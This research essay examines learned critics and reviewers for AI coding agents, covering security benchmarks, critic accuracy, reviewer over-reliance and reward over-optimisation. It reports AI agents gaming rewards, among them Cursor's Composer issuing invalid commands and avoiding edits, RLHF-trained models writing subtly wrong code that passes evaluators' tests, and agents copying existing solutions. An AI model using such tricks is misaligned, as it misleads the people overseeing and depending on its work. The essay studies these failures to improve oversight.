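Coding agents often write code that works but is insecure. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The instructions describe what the software should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. Six recent agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. About two thirds or more of each agent's working solutions were therefore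 vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported a similar share, over 70%, on an earlier benchmark.

Each task comes from a place where a real project once had a vulnerability, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of all agent code is insecure. They do show how little a user learns about software's security by trying it out. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a document importer handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside its own folder. A user who imports a few documents would find nothing wrong.

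It is harder to measure how long such faults stay hidden. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's signature. Of the new problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of each project. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old.

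If developers kept fixing these problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones should remain. The similar shares suggest that a problem nobody fixes early may stay for a long time. But the two age groups come from different periods, and a problem can also disappear because someone deletes the code around it. 89% of the problems concerned maintainability, such as unused variables, and many of those may not be worth fixing. A manual check found that about 14% of the reported problems were not real.

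Individual cases show more clearly how long serious faults can take to be fixed. In one project, the coding agent Devin used a variable that didn't exist, which made a function crash when it ran. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In a Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot built a database query directly from text that a user could supply, which might have let an attacker run their own commands. That code stayed for several weeks. A survival label would have missed either repair if it came after the merge.

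Some faults become publicly known vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 vulnerabilities disclosed between May 2025 and 24 March 2026 that it traced to AI-written code, and rates 43 of them as critical or high severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise may simply reflect growth in AI-written code. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers find the commit that introduced a vulnerability by working back from the one that fixed it, and only 24% of the security advisories they scanned came with a fix. They also count a commit only if an AI tool left its signature.

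This doesn't mean that agents write worse code than people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found possible security weaknesses in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' merged pull requests introduce bugs about as often as human ones, or less often. Agents may get easier tasks, though, and both studies count only faults that someone found or that match a known pattern. A critic trained on merges of human code would miss hidden faults in much the same way.

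Faults that an agent has deliberately concealed may also pass, since users are unlikely to have flagged many examples of them.

Developers could improve the labels by waiting before assigning them. The method Georgia Tech uses for vulnerabilities would also work for ordinary bug fixes, and using it would change some labels from success to failure. But serious cases are scarce. The 78 known vulnerabilities are far fewer than the 5,349 survival labels at OpenHands, which were already too few to train a good critic. Waiting six months would also mean training the critic on the work of agents that many users have since replaced.

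### When serious faults are rare

A low base rate hurts precision, and serious faults are rarer than ordinary ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 changes have a serious fault, and a critic catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the other changes:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No serious fault | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags are right, but the critic is still very useful to a team that checks every flag. Reading the 108 flagged changes turns up nine serious faults, whereas reading 108 changes at random would turn up about one. An accepted change has about a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault, compared with 1% before the review.

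It is hard to get people to take the twelfth alarm seriously after 11 false ones. For half of its alarms to be right, the critic could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of the good changes. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but the critic would then miss more of the ten faults.

Real critics may do much worse than this. The OpenHands survival critic rejects about a third of failing segments and 13% of good ones. If it rejected serious faults at the same rate as other failures, it would catch about 3 of the 10 and raise about 129 false alarms. It could catch even fewer, because it learned to recognize failure from code that users changed, and the most dangerous faults may be in code they left alone.

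Training on developers' reactions to these alarms could make matters worse. If developers dismiss 99 of the 108 warnings, a filter like Atlassian's comment ranker would learn that developers rarely act on such warnings and might then withhold all of them, including the nine that were right. A company can prevent this by exempting warnings about severe faults from the filter, or by weighting each missed fault by the harm it could do.

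### New users, products and agents

The best OpenHands critic scored an AUC of 0.69 on sessions with the same product that supplied its training data. Wang and colleagues held out whole conversations for the test but don't describe holding out particular users, companies or agents. They warn that a critic trained in one setting may not work for other users or products.

A critic trained on user feedback can miss differences in users' standards. A shop owner may be pleased with an export button that the agent added without being asked, while a hospital may see the same button as a threat to patients' privacy. A critic trained on feedback from many small shops would probably be too lenient for the hospital.

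Users also differ in how well they can spot faults in code. Wu and colleagues cite research which found that beginners are the most enthusiastic users of "vibe coding", where the user describes the software and leaves the coding to an agent. If a beginner keeps every line of a segment because the page looks right, the segment gets a survival of 1, the same as if an expert had kept every line after checking it carefully. A critic trained mostly on beginners' sessions could therefore learn a very low standard.

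Revert rates also vary by agent. Kraishan followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each and looked for commits whose messages indicated a revert. The revert rate was 6.1% for OpenAI Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. All of these pull requests, including the reverted ones, would count as successes in the training data of a critic trained on merges. Searching commit messages misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and the rates may differ partly because people give different agents different kinds of work.

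Different measures can also rank the agents differently. Devin had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's study, but Liu and colleagues found that it introduced the fewest problems per commit of the five tools they compared. A critic might learn to score code in Devin's style lower or higher depending on which of these outcomes it was trained on. What it learned would not be much use once Devin switched to a new model.

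The OpenHands survival critic without rubrics did worse than chance on Claude Opus 4.5's attempts, which is some evidence of such shortcuts. The best rubric critic avoided this, but both agents in that test ran on Anthropic's models and OpenHands' own software, so the test only weakly checked whether the critic could judge another company's agent.

Wang and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the distribution of critic scores. A sudden shift would be a useful warning, but the average score could stay the same while the critic becomes less accurate. If a new agent makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, its scores might even rise. A better check would be to have experts review a sample of the new agent's work and compare their verdicts with the critic's.

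### Does an AI review change how people read code?

A critic's misses do more harm if people stop looking for faults themselves. Trębacz warns about this, but also reports that OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes. That would be good evidence against harmful over-reliance, but she gives no figures.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI review affects developers' code reviews. They planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but presented them as AI-generated.

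| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Issues the developer added (average) | Time in minutes (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 37 |
| GPT-4 review | 50% | 4.7 | 42 |
| Complete review | 100% | 5.6 | 50 |

GPT-4 found 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who were given its reviews found 50%, so they added few of the faults it had missed. If they had searched as well as they did without help, and if their finds had been independent of GPT-4's, the total would have been about 71%. Some of the shortfall may come from people and GPT-4 noticing the same easy faults, but the developers also concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. With GPT-4's help they reported more issues overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

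The developers judged the comments for themselves and dropped about a fifth of GPT-4's. The AI reviews didn't make them significantly more confident. The reviews also didn't save time, since the developers had to check each comment, though the differences in time could be due to chance.

This experiment was small, with 24 reviews for each starting point, and it used GPT-4, an old model. Almost every AI review contained comments, so we can learn little from it about how people respond to a review with none, or to a high score. I would guess that a clean result reduces scrutiny further, because it gives the reader no particular line to examine. Yang and colleagues still cited the experiment in October 2026 as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from the same month, calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including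 whether they defer too readily to automation.

Less human scrutiny can be harmless if the critic catches more serious faults than the reading it replaces. Suppose careful reading catches 5 of the 10 serious faults in 1,000 changes, and a team decides to read only the changes its critic flags. The team is much better off if the critic flags nine of the faults and the team confirms them all, but worse off if the critic flags only three. Tired reviewers may be easy to outperform, given how rarely Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands.

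A team may not find out which case it is in, because people who stop reading accepted changes also stop correcting them. The faulty code stays in place, and a new critic trained on the team's feedback learns that the old critic was right to accept it.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments, which protects independent judgement but saves no time. It takes less work to have someone carefully read a random sample of accepted changes without knowing the critic's verdict. But with one serious fault in 892 accepted changes, a sample of 50 would have only about a 6% chance of including it, so a team would need a large sample or planted faults to measure the critic's misses.

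## What happens when agents are optimised to satisfy the critic?

A critic sometimes scores bad work too highly. If a program keeps the highest-scoring attempts, or trains an agent on the scores, it also favours the bad work that the critic overrates. Over-optimisation happens when a program pushes the score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off or falls.

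Suppose a critic gives higher scores to changes that include a test, because tested code was usually better in its training data. Now suppose an agent rewarded for high scores has to fix an orders page that wrongly lists the oldest order first. The agent could learn to add a test that only checks whether the page loads, which would raise its score without fixing the list.

### The best-of-n law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in answers written by GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. They then generated n answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy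 score, and measured its gold score.

As n grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell. It closely followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The distance d describes how far selection shifts the answers from what the model normally writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection,

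KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The number α sets how much selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. Both depend on the proxy.

For n = 8, ln n is about 2.08 and (n − 1) ÷ n is 0.875, so KL is about 1.20 and d is about 1.10. The gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, so choosing among eight answers goes past the peak only if β is more than about 46% of α. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law gives:

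| Answers (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their results well up to n = 60,000. Selecting from eight attempts is mild by comparison. But nobody has published α and β for a critic of coding agents, and a poor critic could reach its peak much earlier. Proxies trained on more data were less over-optimised, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The OpenHands survival critic learned from 4,266 real survival labels, which is not a reassuringly large number, although survival labels are a different kind of data from comparisons.

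### Selection on code

Newer results on code show that selection can do harm with far fewer attempts. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the fact that best-of-n selection depends mostly on the critic's very highest scores. If Q(u) is the average true quality of attempts at score rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest, the expected quality of the winner is

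V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

When a critic picks the highest-scoring of eight attempts, half of its picks come from the top 8% of scores. With 64 attempts, half come from the top 1%. A critic that ranks most attempts correctly can therefore still choose badly if it is wrong about the few it scores highest.

When the critic picks the highest-scoring of several attempts, the effect of adding more attempts depends on the critic's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the attempt's quality, more attempts never hurt on average. If hugely inflated scores are more common than in a bell curve, they eventually fill the top ranks as attempts are added, and selection becomes no better than picking at random.

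Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved MBPP+, the only programming task. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and correctness had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when it chose among 32. For three others, choosing by score was always worse than not choosing, and correctness fell by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

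These were general reward models judging short programs, and the other seven had no such problem on code. Some of the six may also have been poor judges in general, since a model's overall ranking accuracy predicted the harm almost as well as the quality of its top scores did. The same may be true of the OpenHands critic that was trained only on benchmark attempts, which made worse choices than random selection.

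*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that selection changes which outputs the critic has to judge, so the critic's average accuracy may not carry over. A team with some labelled attempts can check for this before deciding how many attempts to run.

### Revising and training

Selection is usually the weakest of the three ways to optimise against a critic, because it can only choose among attempts the agent would have made anyway. Revising until the critic accepts is stronger, because the agent sees the critic's objections and can change the code they refer to. Training on the critic's score is usually the strongest. It changes the agent itself, so a trick that earns a high score on one task can carry over to all later ones.

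This order is only a rule of thumb. Choosing among 60,000 attempts might exploit a critic more than a single revision would. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than selection does. Stronger optimisation doesn't necessarily give a worse result either. In their experiments, the gold score rose higher under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n selection before it declined.

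Revision has helped in some tests with critics of code. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, solutions kept improving over five rounds of critiques. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, show how it can also do harm. Their system works as follows:

1. A test agent reads the description of the problem and writes a test for it, without access to any attempted fix.
2. The software checks that the test fails on the unrepaired code, and then freezes it.
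3. A repair agent writes a fix. If the fix fails the test, the repair agent receives the output and can revise up to five times, but it can't change the test.
4. The system submits the first fix that passes. The repair agent can also submit a fix that fails, if it thinks the test is wrong.

Without tests, the repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. When it revised its work to satisfy tests written by the same model, Qwen-3.5-35B, it solved only 57.3%, a net loss of about 20 problems out of 500. Only 22.2% of the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix, so the agent often received misleading feedback.

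Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give a small example of training against a critic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, with rewards from a judge that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. When the judge had 4 billion parameters, its scores rose during training, but the model's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's final score on real tests was 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached when the rewards came from running the tests.

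The decline looks like over-optimisation, though Plesner and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with that. They ran each judge once, and the judge's scores and the real test scores came from different problems. Even training with the weak judge was much better than no training, since the model had started at 0.487.

Random errors did much less damage. When the experimenters reversed all the verdicts for a problem 20% of the time, the average score fell by less than one percentage point, although their margin of error allows for a loss of almost three. An agent can learn to exploit an error that recurs whenever the code has a certain feature, but not one that occurs at random.

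*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes such a feature. The team trained agents to build web pages, with rewards from judges that looked at the code or at screenshots. The agents learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. Another judge operated the page in a browser, for example by clicking its buttons. Agents trained with that judge scored higher on test problems, and their code stayed about the same length.

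A learned critic can also be a good source of rewards. *SWE-RM* reports that an agent trained with its critic's scores solved 3 percentage points more problems on the first try than one trained with test results. It cautions that a critic that is good at choosing among attempts may still be a poor source of rewards. For training, its scores should separate good work from bad in general and match each attempt's true chance of success.

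All these judges and critics predict test results or assess general quality. Wang and colleagues used the OpenHands critic to select attempts and training examples, but don't report training an agent to maximise the critic's score. It is therefore unclear how quickly an agent would learn to exploit a critic that predicts which code users will keep.

### One critic for training, another for users

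If a company trains an agent to satisfy a critic and then gives users the same critic, the critic's approval becomes much weaker evidence that a code change is good. During training, the agent had thousands of chances to learn which mistakes that critic misses.

OpenAI separates the critic used in training from the reviewer that people use, mainly because they have different requirements. Trębacz and her co-authors explain that the training critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. It can also be given extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. The reviewer often has to work with an incomplete description and unfamiliar conventions, for a reader with little time. It has to infer the intent and withhold comments when its confidence is too low.

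A training critic could have a complete specification for the order list, such as "newest first, and no other changes to the page", so it could penalise the export button as a clear violation. The shipped reviewer might only have a pull request titled "Add order list" and would have to decide whether the button is worth a comment.

OpenAI also argues that sharing one critic could damage both uses. An agent that over-optimises for its reward may become excessively cautious or write in an artificial style, which would frustrate users. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that compares shared and separate critics. The separation is incomplete, because the Codex agent and the Codex reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks.

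### Work that convinces people

The problem remains when people replace the critic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. The training made the models more convincing but not more correct. On programming tasks, they learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the human evaluators had written. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

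Ordinary training had unintentionally made the models misleading. The study concludes that success at detecting deliberately misleading models is a poor guide to detecting models that became misleading unintentionally. A critic trained on those evaluators' verdicts would probably have learned to approve the same wrong programs.

Since then, at least one company has begun to train a coding agent continuously on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. A full cycle takes about five hours.

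Composer found at least two ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one whenever it was likely to fail the task, and so avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

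Both tricks were visible in simple statistics. An agent that learned to leave faults where users don't look would be much harder to catch, because users' measured reactions would improve.

### When agent and critic share a blind spot

A critic is most useful if it misses different faults from the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 faults and finds 75 of them when it checks its own work. A critic that also catches 75% of faults would catch about 19 of the remaining 25 if the faults it misses were unrelated to those the agent misses. If it missed the same faults as the agent, it would catch none of the 25.

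Tao and colleagues give an example in which code fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may fix the ordinary case and then write a passing test for it. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help. In a real Django problem, the first fix let an empty list get past a check, and a separate test agent wrote a test that exposed the error. But Tao and colleagues point out that separate agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

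*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judge models tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. One of the judges, Gemma 2 27B, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. The study wasn't about code review, but if the trend holds there, choosing a critic from a different company will help less as models improve. Shared blind spots may partly explain the Codex reviewer's lower recall on code written by Codex, especially with a small budget.

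Critics can also lose their independence through how they evaluate code. When the Qwen team used a model to evaluate whole projects, the evaluator sometimes repaired the code before judging it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explained away failures. *The Verification Horizon* reports that clearer instructions improved the evaluator's judgements, but adding too many rules made them worse.

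### Fresh feedback and updated critics

Each round of training changes the agent that the critic judges, and Yao and colleagues found that learned critics of unfinished runs can be sensitive to such changes. Feedback on the current agent's work should therefore be more reliable than feedback on an earlier version's.

Cursor's results support this to some extent. In a comparison between groups of users, the updated model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation, but they don't report a comparison with older data.

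*The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues against turning user feedback into a fixed reward model. Users want such varied things that a model can learn only a simplified version of what they want, and a stronger agent will exploit the difference. The Qwen team instead trained its agent directly on 125,528 sessions, using a general model to label users' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The best method made the agent more likely to produce work that users had liked and less likely to produce work they had rejected. The agent trained this way solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained simply to imitate the same sessions.

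The main experiments don't include an agent trained with a learned critic, so they don't show that avoiding one is better. Earlier evidence also complicates the argument. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise, in much the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found that a larger answering model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, though neither model could run commands or search for loopholes as today's agents can.

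The Qwen team's better-supported claim is that developers should keep updating whatever checks the agent, even if it is a set of tests. In 4.32% of training runs, the agent looked up an existing solution, such as the original pull request, and 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. The team added a monitor that reads the whole run and penalises such tricks. Another agent regularly examines recent runs and adds new tricks to the monitor's list.

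Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of problems solved without a known trick rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share solved with one fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone comparing only pass rates would have chosen the worse agent. But the monitor also determines what counts as a trick, so a pass that relies on an unknown trick still counts as honest.

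### Auditing accepted changes

Experts could audit a random sample of accepted changes after each round of training to detect when the critic's scores no longer reflect the quality of the work. If the share of good changes fell from 80% to 70%, a team would need to audit about 290 changes from before the drop and 290 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an increase in ordinary faults this way is feasible, but detecting an increase in rare, serious ones is not.

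The evidence for audits is indirect. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the judge's scores kept improving, and only the real tests showed that the model was getting worse. An audit would serve the same purpose as those tests, but auditors should run the code and be given enough time, since agents can learn to write code that looks right but isn't. Developers should also keep the audit results out of the training data, or the agent may learn to satisfy the auditors too.

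### Tests from a trained model

A test gives the agent less room to exploit superficial features than a score does, because the code has to behave in a certain way to pass. But the test has to check the right behaviour. Tao and colleagues therefore trained their test agent, first on 5,000 examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning. They rewarded a test only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. They gave a higher reward if it also separated other correct fixes from incorrect ones. The share of tests that met the basic requirement rose from 22.2% to 62.2%.

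They also trained the repair agent, both to solve problems on the first try and to revise its work after a failed test. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified that each combination solved:

| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Qwen | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
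| One of the benchmark's own tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The complete system solved 72.6%, 11.4 points more than the original agent without tests. Training the repair agent accounts for 7.1 of those points and the tests for the other 4.3. The system also used more computation, so part of the gain may come from giving the agent more chances.

The tests work best when a problem involves only one behaviour. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a fix usually has to satisfy several tests, GPT-5.6 improved by only 0.7 points with tests it had written itself, compared with 11.8 points with feedback from the benchmark's tests. The trained test agent also did poorly in some languages it hadn't trained on, and met the basic requirement on just 2.4% of Java problems. In the shop example, a good test would catch the wrong order but probably not the unrequested export button.

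In these results, the quality of the critic's tests seems to have mattered more than whether the critic came from another model family. The untrained Qwen agent gained 4.1 points from GPT-5.6's tests and lost 3.9 with its own model's tests, which seems to favour a different family. But GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified from its own tests, and the trained Qwen agent gained 4.3 from tests by another trained copy of the same model. A team should therefore first look for a critic that catches real faults in its agent's work, and prefer another family when two candidates do this about equally well.
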